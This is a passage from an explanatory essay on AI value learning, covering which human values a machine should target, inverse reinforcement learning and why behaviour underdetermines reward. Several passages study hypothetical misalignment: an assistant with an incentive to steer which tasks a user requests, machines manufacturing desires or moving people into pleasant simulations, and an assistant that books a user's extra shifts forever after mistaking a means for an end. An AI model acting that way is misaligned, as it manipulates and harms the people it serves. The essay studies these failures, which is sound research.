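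Other readers questioned the statistic itself. In a discussion of the essay on another forum, one objected that heritability could not support the conclusions Miller drew from it. Miller asked what measure would be better, and the reader could not suggest one.

Miller's evidence refutes the view that all people start with identical brains and that upbringing explains the rest, but neither Byrnes nor Pope holds that view. Byrnes's own explanation is hard to test, though. Byrnes admits to not knowing what kind of reward function would make authoritarianism attractive, and if researchers can always attribute a heritable value to some unknown reward, the explanation has the same problem as Stigler and Becker's consumption capital. Researchers would learn more by starting from a known genetic difference, measuring its effect on reward, and then following the desires that people develop. The MC4R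 experiments are a start, but they tested a preference for fatty korma, which is very different from a political opinion.

### How far people's reward functions differ

Some people have different innate reward functions for food, since the MC4R results are hard to explain in any other way. There is good evidence that people also differ in patience, generosity and moral or political values, and that genes contribute to many of these differences. But nobody has traced how genes affect these values, and the effect may come through skills, beliefs and circumstances as well as rewards. There is a strong case that people learn different desires, because even identical twins who grow up together end up with different values, although measurement error exaggerates the difference.

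The evidence is weakest for company, on which Ana and Ben differ most. People in the isolation experiments varied widely in how much they craved company, but the experiments could not show whether these differences came from innate weights, set-points or attachments to particular friends. Statistical models can estimate a person's weights from many choices, but these weights only summarise behaviour until someone changes the person's circumstances and sees which choices stay the same. A helper could easily try this with Ben by telling him what is for supper, offering him a good meal at home, and seeing whether he still goes out.

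## Which of a person's values a machine should learn

Telling Ben what is for supper would help to show what he prefers this evening. Anyone who designs a machine to help him has a further decision to make, because his choice of evening is only one sign of what he values. Butlin starts from a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that AI systems should learn what individual people value and derive their objectives from it. But people value things in many different ways, so which of them should a machine learn? Suppose an assistant on Ana's phone can arrange her evenings:

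| What the assistant learns | In Ana's case | What it would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | She watches videos most evenings | Line up more videos |
| Desires | She wants to play the piano | Book lessons |
| Evaluative beliefs | She thinks she ought to see more of her father | Arrange visits |
| Learned estimates | Her brain has come to expect a lot from the sound of a new message | Send her messages |
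| Innate reward | She was born to respond to food, warmth and company | Keep her fed, warm and in company |

Ana values everything in the middle column in some sense, but she would have a different life under each version of the assistant.

### Butlin's test

Butlin proposes testing a set of a person's values by turning it into a measure and imagining that the person's life scores highly on it. If that life would not be good for them, those values are a bad target.

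Applying the test requires some idea of what makes a life good for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard kinds of theory. Hedonists hold that only the balance of pleasure over pain matters. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. Objective list theorists hold that goods such as knowledge and friendship improve a life, and that their value does not consist only in pleasure or satisfied desire. Butlin uses such a list as a rough checklist. It includes pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, and "perfectionist" goods such as knowledge, achievement and excellence in work or play.

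Designers who already have a list of what is good for people still need a machine that learns values, because the list doesn't include how much company Ben needs or which friends he would miss. The machine would have to learn that from Ben. The list can only help designers catch a badly chosen target.

The test also covers only what is good for the person whose values the machine learns. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that sociopaths and sadists have preferences too. A sadist might flourish if a machine pursued a target that passes Butlin's test, so other people would need separate protection.

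### Innate reward as a target

Innate reward is an attractive target because a person's other values grow out of it. If Ana had grown up in another country she would love different friends and dishes, but she would have been born with the same reward function. Butlin's case that a high-reward life would be a good one goes roughly as follows:

1. People innately find food and some social interactions rewarding, and injury and illness punishing.
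2. High levels of social reward require real friendships and family relationships.
3. A high-reward life would therefore contain plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering, and happiness would presumably follow.
4. Progress in learning is also rewarding, so the life would contain knowledge and developed abilities as well.

Butlin only supposes that the second premise is true, and it is doubtful. According to Byrnes, the social instincts depend on crude detectors for faces, voices and signs of attention. If that is right, an artificial companion with a warm voice might trigger these detectors, and Ana could get a lot of social reward without having a friend. Similarly, a person who finds dessert rewarding when full can get a lot of reward by overeating.

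Without the fourth premise, someone who was well fed and well loved but never learned anything could have a perfect score. Butlin supports this premise with psychologists' work on intrinsic motivation to learn, explore and play, and with computer scientists' theories that learning progress is itself a reward. But a reward for progress depends on how fast someone is improving, whatever they are learning, so an endless supply of new video games might provide as much of this reward as a medical degree. Butlin says only that other rewards may account for achievement and excellence, and makes no separate case for virtue.

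### Brain stimulation, pleasure and multiple reward functions

Butlin also gives three reasons to doubt that innate reward is a suitable target, even if these premises are true.

It is unclear where the agent ends and its environment begins. Ana's brain generates her reward signals, but in standard reinforcement learning they reach the agent from outside. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, therefore argues that the agent in the technical sense is something like a homunculus, a little person inside her head, and that the rest of her brain is part of its environment. On this view, an electrode that produced the same signal as an apple would be just as rewarding, so a life of brain stimulation would score very highly. If the agent is instead the whole of Ana, and the rewards are things like apples and friends, the electrode gives her no reward. The mathematics works with either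 boundary, so designers would have to choose one on other grounds.

Another problem is that it is unclear how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same thing, any very pleasant life is highly rewarding, even a simulated one. More recently, Butlin suggested in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that a pleasant experience evaluates something and motivates a response to it, perhaps by causing a learning update. Pleasure could then contribute to learning without being reward.

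The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a simulated life in 1974. His Experience Machine gives people any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, and they do not know that they are connected to it. Nozick thought that connecting would be a mistake, because people want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reviews experiments that appear to weaken this objection to hedonism, which philosophers long treated as decisive. In two surveys, 84% and 71% of people declined to connect. But when participants in a small study imagined that they were already connected, only 13% chose to return to reality. Another survey asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine, and 55% chose the machine.

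A preference for leaving things as they are would explain much of this pattern. Some people also ignored the terms of the thought experiment. In one study, about a third of those who refused worried about things the description ruled out, such as the machine breaking down.

A cleaner version compares two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one simulated. In one such experiment, more than 90% of people preferred the real life, but the researcher did not let them answer that the two were equally good. Choosing reality also sacrifices no pleasure in this version, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it.

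These results don't settle whether hedonism is true, but they give designers a reason for caution. If hedonism is false, a machine that moved people into pleasant simulations would deprive them of much that matters. They might never complain, because they would not know what had happened, and if they found out, most might choose to stay.

Finally, Butlin doubts whether the brain's several learning systems share a single reward function. Suppose Ana's habits respond mainly to sugar and her planning responds more to how she will feel tomorrow. A machine designed to maximise her innate reward would then have two functions to choose from, and her biology might not specify how to combine them. Butlin also takes Juechems and Summerfield's work to suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong model of human choice, in which case people have no reward function for a machine to learn. This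 doubt is the hardest to get around because designers cannot create a single reward function in someone who has several or none, though they can decide that electrodes and simulations don't count.

### Choices, desires and considered judgement

The alternatives to innate reward also have trouble with Butlin's test. Choices are the easiest to observe, but people make mistakes, and they choose things that are bad for them, as addicts do. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which a child points at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receives the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A machine that took their choices at face value would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

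To allow for people's mistakes, a machine needs a standard for judging their choices other than the choices themselves, and such a standard is difficult to infer from behaviour. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that more data cannot solve this problem. People may be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe, so facts about their conduct do not establish what is good.

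If the machine instead aimed to satisfy people's desires, it could do well by creating desires that are easy to satisfy. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. Anyone who misses a dose suffers severely. If a better life is simply one with more satisfied desires, people should start taking the drug, because they would gain and satisfy a strong desire every day. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the problem of created desires for AI systems that interact with people and so influence what they want.

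Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole handles the drug case, since Ana would rather not be an addict, but it does not correct for ignorance or false beliefs. Ben may sincerely want to go out tonight because he wrongly expects a feast. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan raised in a monastery who can remain a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay because he has no idea what the other two lives are like, although he might be much better off as a gardener. People may also want things from an AI system that do them little good. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the examples of preferring flattery to truth and quick answers to real understanding.

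These cases suggest a better target, which is what people would want if they knew the facts and thought carefully. Using it requires deciding how long they should think and which version of them should do the thinking. Sotala notes that when people resolve one moral dilemma, the losing intuition may weaken, which can change how they resolve the next. Ana might therefore reach different values depending on which question she considered first, even if she was equally careful in either order. After ten years of reflection, she might also want a life that doesn't appeal to her today. If she would love opera once she was fully informed but is bored by it now, taking her tonight would not satisfy any desire she has now.

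Reflection can also leave a person with strange desires. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her, while others think the case shows that even an informed person can fail to want what is good.

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for aligning AI with people's aspirations, avoids some of these difficulties by setting some requirements in advance. It proposes that AI systems should always be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, because people would want this on reflection. This prediction is plausible for most people, but the same rules would apply to someone who had thought hard and still wanted comforting falsehoods.

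### Sotala's learned evaluations

Sotala proposes that human values are concepts the brain has learned. These concepts cover situations in which a person has previously received rewards, and the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. The brain records at least part of its value function as affect, the good or bad feeling that a concept carries. For Ana, the idea of her oldest friend feels good because many evenings with that friend were rewarding.

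Affect behaves in some ways as a value function should. It changes with bodily needs, as rats' liking for salt does. It also spreads backwards from an outcome to whatever leads to it. Someone who fears snakes may refuse trips to the zoo, and later become anxious about any situation in which a friend might suggest one.

A machine using this definition would learn what Ana finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use that map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would estimate how much reward she would get from living with it and how she would then come to feel about it.

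Sotala argues that a machine needs this kind of detail because a list of preferences does not show how they extend to new situations. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Landowners probably lost little that they cared about, but a machine could work that out only if it knew why they had wanted control.

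On Butlin's test, this target captures achievement and particular friendships better than innate reward does, because any concept can become a value. But it also includes values that people have learned badly. If someone attacked Ana on a certain street years ago, the machine might keep her away from it long after it had become safe. Relying on predictions of how she would come to feel is also risky, because a pleasant simulation or an addictive drug could change her feelings so that she favoured it. Sotala's safeguard is to judge the machine's actions by Ana's current values, so the machine must not rewrite her brain if she would object to that.

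The proposal also depends on the distinction between wanting and liking. Sotala focuses on liking because something a person wants without liking may be a compulsion, but describes this as a preliminary conjecture. Sotala acknowledges that the brain may have several learning mechanisms, that the theory does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, and that it is not yet specific enough to yield new predictions.

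### The case for norms instead of rewards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues, argues against using any reward or utility function as the general target. One reason it gives is that people don't always rank their options. Suppose Ana can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no view about which is better overall. A machine that represents her preferences with a utility function has to rank the two anyway, and might then steer her towards one before she has made up her mind.

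Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences contain too little information to represent values, because a preference for one thing over another leaves out the reasons for it. A value such as helpfulness could be added to a reward function as a weighted feature, like food or company, but judging whether an act was helpful is much harder than checking whether a room is warm. It requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other if possible, and then acts. In this model, Ana can judge both countries on freedom and on security without having a fixed amount of freedom she would trade for a given amount of security.

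A system that works across many tasks can also have an incentive to influence which tasks it gets. Suppose an assistant earns an average of 1 point for booking a restaurant and 0.5 for helping with a tax return, which is easier to get wrong. If its objective is to maximize its total points over all tasks, it has an incentive to persuade Ana to ask for restaurant bookings. Making the reward depend on the task does not remove this incentive, because the assistant still earns more when she asks for a booking than for tax help.

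Their alternative is to align each system with norms suited to its social role. They argue that developers already do something like this when they train language models on human feedback. Raters who compare two answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accepts this interpretation and adds that the training signal stays fixed once the raters have given their judgements, while users and the world continue to change.

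A general assistant should be held to the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant remains uncertain about what the user wants and is careful about carrying preferences from one setting to another. It may refuse to harm other people. When Ana is deciding whether to emigrate, it helps her understand both options and does not pretend to know which is better. It also lets her values change through experience and reflection, without manipulating them.

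This approach avoids some of the dangers of maximising a measure of Ana's life, but the assistant still has to understand her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, so when Ana asks for another video, the assistant might remind her about the piano. But it can only do that if it knows the piano matters more to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that assistants will have to learn each user's preferences, and they leave it to society to decide what a good assistant is, which means combining many people's views.

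### Keeping reward as a model of the person

Reward functions can still be useful for understanding people, even if a machine should not maximise them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept them for limited tasks in which people readily trade one good against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They also value reward functions for being compact. A list of all Ana's preferences between possible futures could express more than a reward function, but it would be impossibly long and would not help with a choice missing from it.

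Reward also helps explain how people's values change. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the states an agent pursues from the measure of success by which it learns to pursue them. Ana pursues ice cream, and the measure is the value that her reward signals convey when she eats it. A utility function takes her liking for ice cream as given, so it cannot explain how she acquired it. The essay also argues that people who are still learning need a common measure to decide when to try something new and when to stay with what they know. This argument relies on the view, common among neuroscientists, that the brain compares options on a single scale. Critics who doubt that the brain represents the values of actions at all would not accept that view.

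*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives another reason to model where values come from. People value many things because they expect them to lead to other things they value, so a machine could infer some values from others. For example, if it has learned that Ana grinds coffee beans only to make coffee, it could predict that she would be happy to buy ground coffee.

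De Font-Reaulx's account of reward as evidence suggests how to use such a model without making reward the target. De Font-Reaulx shows that an agent can learn the correct values from noisy reward signals if the errors average out and certain other conditions hold. The agent fails if the errors are systematic, for example if healthy eating matters but the signal responds to sugar. A machine that learned from Ana's rewards would have the same problem with sweets, drugs and flattery. It would need other evidence to correct these errors, such as what she thinks when she looks back on a month of evenings.

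The orphan monk could benefit from a machine that combined this kind of model with the norms of a good assistant. It might predict from how he responds to the monastery's kitchen and vegetable beds that he would love gardening, although he has never chosen it or said he wants it. It would tell him what a gardener's life is like and, if he was interested, help him arrange to try it for a month, but it would not move him out of the monastery on the basis of its prediction.

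## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

To predict that the orphan monk would love gardening, a machine would have to infer what he finds rewarding from what he does. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by searching for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

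Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the problem for a person who acts optimally in an environment that the observer understands. A reward function explains the person's behaviour if no other action, in any situation, would lead to more discounted reward. Ben went out to a modest supper with friends, which scores 1 for food, 1 for warmth and 2 for company. He could have had a good meal alone, which scores 2, 1 and 0. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are his weights for food, warmth and company, they must satisfy

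w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃ ≥ 2w₁ + w₂

which simplifies to 2w₃ ≥ w₁. Ben's true weights (1, 1, 3) satisfy this, but so do equal weights, and so do weights of zero, which make every evening equally good. Ng and Russell call this surplus of answers degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward function that puts the observed behaviour furthest ahead of the alternatives. If each weight has to lie between 0 and 3, that rule gives Ben a 3 for company and a 0 for food. A machine that used it would conclude that he doesn't care whether he eats.

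The assumption of optimal behaviour also makes the method fragile. If Ben stays in on one evening out of a hundred, both options must be optimal, so a unit of company must be worth exactly half as much to him as a unit of food.

### The noisily rational model

Most later work assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the noisily rational model, the probability of a choice rises with the exponential of its value. Ben's reward is 8 for going out and 3 for staying in, so

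P(Ben goes out) = exp(8/σ) / (exp(8/σ) + exp(3/σ))

where σ is the amount of noise. When σ is close to 0, he almost always takes the better option, and when it is very large, he might as well toss a coin. Ana's rewards are 7 for staying in and 6 for going out, so her choices are less predictable than his at the same noise level:

| Noise σ | Ben goes out | Ana stays in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 73.1% |
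| 5 | 73.1% | 55.0% |

When a choice has later consequences, the total expected reward that follows from it replaces the reward for one evening.

Psychologists proposed this rule in the 1950s, and economists and computer scientists later built it into models of decisions over time. Kang (2026) derives it in two ways in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. In the economists' version, Ben always takes the best option, but his rewards include temporary influences the observer can't see, such as a headache. In the computer scientists' version, there are no hidden influences, but Ben gets some reward for being unpredictable, so he randomises on purpose. Kang proves that both versions give the same probabilities, so no record of Ben's choices could show which is right.

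A third possibility is that Ben's rare evenings at home are mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find this interpretation in an early Bayesian version of the method. A helper should leave Ben at home if he has a headache, but remind him how much he enjoys his friends if he is staying in by mistake.

To fit the model, a machine adjusts the weights until the model's predicted average evening matches the observed one. Suppose Ben's noise level is 1 and the machine starts by giving him equal weights of 1. The model then predicts that he will go out 73% of the time and average 1.46 units of company and 1.27 of food. In fact he goes out 99.3% of the time and averages 1.99 units of company and 1.01 of food. The machine therefore raises the weight on company and lowers the weight on food. Repeating small steps like this leads to weights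 of (0.2, 1, 2.6), which reproduce Ben's behaviour exactly.

These methods work well for some practical tasks. Rawat and Rust describe a model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data not used to train it. They also describe a system for Google Maps that learned from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The system improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

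### What more observation can settle

The weights (0.2, 1, 2.6) predict Ben's evenings perfectly, but they are not his weights. Behaviour can fail to determine a reward function for three different reasons:

| Reason | In Ben's case | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling leaves choices unchanged | Weights of (1, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 6) rank every evening the same way | No, but it does no harm when predicting or helping one person |
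| The observer has seen few environments | Weights of (1, 1, 3) and (0.2, 1, 2.6) fit the same choice between two evenings | Yes, if Ben faces sufficiently different choices |
| The observer does not know the planner | Ben might love company, or hate it and be bad at avoiding it | No |

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the ambiguity caused by rescaling rewards from the ambiguity caused by observing too few environments. They prove that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every reward, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. Noise does not remove this rescaling ambiguity because, as with the simulated eaters in the depression study, choices reveal the size of rewards only relative to the noise. The rescaling ambiguity becomes a serious problem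 only when comparing Ben's gains with Ana's.

More varied choices would correct the machine's weights for Ben. Suppose it offers him two equally warm meals to eat alone, one with an extra unit of food. With his true weights and a noise level of 1, he takes the larger meal 73% of the time, while the machine's weights predict 55%. Then it offers him an extra unit of either food or warmth. He chooses each half the time, while the machine's weights predict that he will choose warmth 69% of the time. These two results fix his weights for food and warmth at 1 each, and his choice between the evenings then fixes his weight for company at 3.

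Choices with later consequences are harder to interpret because the observer has to separate present reward from future reward. Ana's friends planned a later feast for anyone who came to tonight's supper, so she went, although the supper itself was worth less to her than a meal at home. An observer who didn't know about the feast would conclude that she preferred the supper. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that, in a single environment, an observer can assign any long-run value to each state and still find a reward function that produces exactly the observed behaviour. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, for example, there are 40 rewards to infer. The probabilities of the actions in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom.

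Cao and colleagues also prove that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different consequences determines the rewards up to a constant. Ana's friends could provide a second environment by inviting everyone to the feast, whether or not they came tonight. Ana would then stay in tonight, and the observer would learn that she went out in the first environment for the feast. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead to outcomes needs only a few environments.

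Researchers can rarely run such experiments on people's lives, so economists often make an assumption instead, such as fixing the reward of one option in each situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction that assumed readers get a reward of zero when they give up on a story. They warn that if an assumption like this is false, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people would do in new circumstances.

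An unknown discount factor can cause the same trouble. In a small test problem with two decision-makers, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found a reward function that fit their behaviour for every pair of discount factors tried. About 40% of these reward functions generalised badly to new tasks.

### When the planner is unknown

All these results assume that the observer knows how people turn rewards into behaviour, either by choosing the best option or by choosing with a certain kind of noise. But people also forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation. A planner is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including these faults. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that if the planner is unknown, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour.

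Suppose a machine knows what Ben would do in every possible situation, so that it has nothing more to learn by watching him. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Pick any reward function, such as one that rewards Ben for being hungry, cold and lonely.
2. A planner is a rule that takes a reward function and returns behaviour. Nothing in this definition requires the behaviour to earn much reward.
3. Define a planner that returns Ben's actual behaviour whatever reward function it is given.
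4. Apply this planner to the reward function from step 1. The result is exactly what Ben does.

The same steps work for every other reward function, so Ben's behaviour cannot rule out any of them. The planner in step 3 is obviously contrived, but some other wrong explanations have more structure. Here are four explanations for Ben's evening with friends, and what a machine would do if it accepted each one and tried to maximise the reward:

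| Explanation | Reward for staying in | Reward for going out | What the machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| He maximises his weights | 3 | 8 | Help him see his friends |
| He minimises the negatives of his weights | −3 | −8 | Keep him hungry, cold and lonely |
| He has no rewards and simply acts this way | 0 | 0 | Anything, since nothing matters to him |
| He is rewarded for whatever he does | 0 | 1 | Help him do what he already does, including his mistakes |

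In the second row, Ben's rewards are the opposite of his true ones, but he also picks the worst option instead of the best, so his choices don't change. In the last row, he gets 1 point for any action he actually takes and 0 for any other, so going out is by definition what he wants, even if he goes out because he wrongly expects a feast.

Mindermann and Armstrong add an earlier result about a machine that does not know the true rewards. Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss. Behaviour does not rule out any reward function, so this one could be the true one.

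In a less technical essay on the same result, Armstrong describes a simple agent that keeps pressing one button until somebody flips a switch, then keeps pressing another. The switch might override what the agent wants, free it to do what it always wanted, or change what it enjoys. Even someone who knows the agent's complete program can't tell which. The same problem arises with people. Suppose Ben leaves parties early when he is sober and stays until three after a few drinks. Alcohol might impair his judgement, relieve his shyness or make parties more fun. A helper would need to know which before deciding whether to call him a taxi at midnight.

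Requiring an explanation to match how the brain produces behaviour might narrow the choice. For example, a planner that ignores rewards poorly describes a brain whose response to food changes with hunger. But someone would still have to decide which brain signals represent what Ben values and which reflect his mistakes, and the doubts about innate reward as a target suggest this would not be easy.

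### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The explanation that Ben likes his friends seems much simpler than the one that he hates them and always does the opposite of what he wants. Mindermann and Armstrong define an explanation as a planner and a reward function together, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that on this measure the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

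Suppose the shortest program for the right explanation of Ben has 10,000 characters. A programmer can extend it by applying its planner to its reward function, which gives Ben's behaviour, and adding a line stating that Ben behaves this way with no reward at all. If the extra instructions take 50 characters, the program for the no-reward explanation needs at most 10,050. The explanation that Ben is rewarded for whatever he does also needs only a few extra instructions, and the reversed explanation needs two minus signs, one for the rewards and one for the planner. The same argument works starting from any other explanation that fits, including the shortest, so the absurd explanations can never be much longer than that one.

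The right explanation of Ben's behaviour is probably longer than one that only reproduces it, because the right one has to separate what he wants from the mistakes he makes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods. A full account of a buyer would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong present the claim that the right explanation is longer as a conjecture. But even if the right explanation were among the simplest, simplicity would not favour it over its reverse.

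The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could make the right explanation of Ben the simplest by inventing a language in which the single character "0" stands for it and every other explanation takes millions of characters, but this builds the answer into the language. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by assuming a "reasonable" one, which has short programs for a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, finding the largest of several numbers and applying a planner to a reward function. The assumption is mild, since ordinary programming languages meet it.

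Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who introduced Armstrong's essay to readers, cautions that the proof applies only to this measure of simplicity. It does not clearly extend to every technique machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models, though Shah thinks it suggests those techniques would fail too.

A reader of the essay proposed requiring the planner to be much better than chance at earning reward. That would exclude the reversed explanation, in which Ben does as badly as possible, and the one in which he has no rewards to earn. It would not exclude the explanation that he is rewarded for whatever he does, because he would then earn the highest reward every time. To exclude that explanation, a machine needs some information about which actions are mistakes.

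### Shared assumptions about mistakes

People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Someone who sees Ben put salt in his coffee will assume he reached for the wrong jar. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude from this agreement that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as acting reasonably. A machine with the same assumptions could make many of the same judgements.

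Another reader argued that a few obvious assumptions would rule out many of the possible reward functions. For example, a person who picks up a knife in the kitchen makes a sandwich and does not stab himself, which seems enough to reject the idea that he always acts against his own wishes. Armstrong replied that a huge number of reward functions would remain after any such test, and that adding enough examples to isolate the right one would amount to writing it by hand. The reader answered that the remaining reward functions would at least be much less dangerous on average.

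The disagreement depends partly on what the machine is for. An assistant that arranges Ben's evenings can do well without knowing his exact reward function, by assuming that he dislikes hunger, prefers true information to false and usually enjoys what he keeps going back to. A machine that could reorganise his whole life would have many more ways to exploit any remaining error.

Human judgements also vary too much to be a complete standard. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People asked about the Allais paradox disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A machine could get the assumption that salt in coffee is a mistake from almost anyone, but its assumption about whether Ben works too hard might depend on whom it asked.

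Even when behaviour seems to reveal a mistake, identifying it requires an assumption about what the person wants. Suppose Ben swaps an apple and an egg for a book, the book for a cap, and the cap for an apple. He has lost an egg and gained nothing. If he later gives up an apple for ten eggs, he apparently wants eggs, so one of his trades was probably a mistake. But this conclusion assumes that Ben doesn't simply enjoy trading.

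### Models of particular biases

A more systematic approach is to describe a known bias mathematically and infer its strength together with the person's preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong discuss two 2015 papers in which Owain Evans and colleagues did this for short-sighted planning and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future.

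Suppose Ben gets 5 points from another hour at a party and 9 points from feeling rested the next day. He divides each reward by 1 plus the number of days until he gets it:

| When he decides | Another hour at the party | Feeling rested | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 5/2 = 2.5 | 9/3 = 3 | Plan to leave early |
| At the party | 5/1 = 5 | 9/2 = 4.5 | Stay |

A machine that treated Ben's mistakes as random noise would infer from his staying at party after party that he prefers another hour there to a good night's sleep. His mistakes all go in the same direction, so they do not average out. A machine that allowed for hyperbolic discounting could also use his plans. His preference would not reverse as the party approached if his discount factor were fixed, so the reversal is evidence of hyperbolic discounting, and the machine could infer that he values rest more than another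 hour at the party.

This is a real improvement, but it depends on having the right list of biases. Ben might also stay because the party turned out better than he expected. The mathematics also does not determine whether his earlier plan or his choice to stay reflects what he wants. Treating the choice to stay as the mistake is another normative assumption, although Ben would probably agree with it the next morning.

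*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that people also change as they learn. Earlier attempts to model human error, including those of Evans and colleagues, assume that a person's behaviour follows a fixed pattern. Someone new to a town may try a different restaurant every week. A model that assumed fixed behaviour might infer that she loves variety, when she is only looking for a place she likes.

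### Inferring some values from others

Even with a good model of Ben's mistakes, a machine would see him make only a tiny fraction of the choices he might face. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* gives the example of a scorpion in the bedroom. Most people have never had to show that they don't want one there, but anyone can predict this because a scorpion threatens their health. In the paper, de Font-Reaulx proposes that machines make the same kind of inference from one value to another.

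In the formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic reward plus its expected effect on other outcomes that the person values. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and good health a value of 0. She believes a vaccination would cut her risk of flu from 40% to 10%. Her expected loss from flu would then fall from 4 to 1, a gain of 3. If the injection hurts and has an intrinsic reward of −1, the vaccination has a total value of 2, so she gets it.

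A machine that took a woman's choice to get a flu vaccine as direct evidence of reward would conclude that she likes injections. If it knew how she expected the vaccine to help, it could infer instead that she wants to avoid flu, and predict that she would welcome a painless nasal spray. It could also predict her preferences about outcomes that nobody has experienced, such as a new kind of catastrophe, as long as they affect things she is known to value.

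This helps extend a set of values, but it does not get around Mindermann and Armstrong's result. Suppose a machine started with the reversed explanation, on which Miriam likes flu and pain but always does the opposite of what she wants. The same formula would give the vaccination a value of −2, and the machine would correctly predict that she gets it. Value-to-value inference therefore needs some correct values to start from and the assumption that people generally choose means that serve their ends. That assumption is plausible, and people rely on it constantly, but some values rest on false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because he thinks it is nearly harmless, and leaves the question open.

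### When a machine mistakes means for ends

Someone who works long hours to pay for visits to a distant friend can look just like someone who loves money. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a machine that even slightly mistakes a means for an end can produce the worst possible result, even though means such as money do help people get what they want.

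Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The common state has a reward of 0, and moving out of it succeeds only with a small probability ε. A successful move leads to an instrumental state with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay indefinitely. Moving again leads to the goal, which has a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state. The aim is to maximise the average reward per step.

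Let ε be 1% and M be 100, and let each step be a week in Ana's life. An ordinary week is worth 0. Occasionally her oldest friend, who lives abroad, is free to see her, and Ana works a week of unpleasant extra shifts, worth −1, to pay for a week-long trip worth 100. She waits 100 weeks on average for a chance to go, so a full cycle averages 102 weeks and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 a week. If she worked extra shifts forever and never travelled, she would get −1 a week, the lowest average possible.

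Now suppose an assistant that plans her time gets everything right except that it thinks a week of extra shifts is worth 5:

| Plan | What the assistant expects per week | What Ana gets per week |
|---|---|---|
| Work extra shifts, then travel | (5 + 100)/102 = 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Work extra shifts forever | 5 | −1 |

The assistant books her shifts forever. With these numbers, a smaller error leads to the same choice. The assistant still books the shifts if it thinks they are worth only 1 point, a hundredth of the value of the trip, because she can always work another shift but can rarely take the trip.

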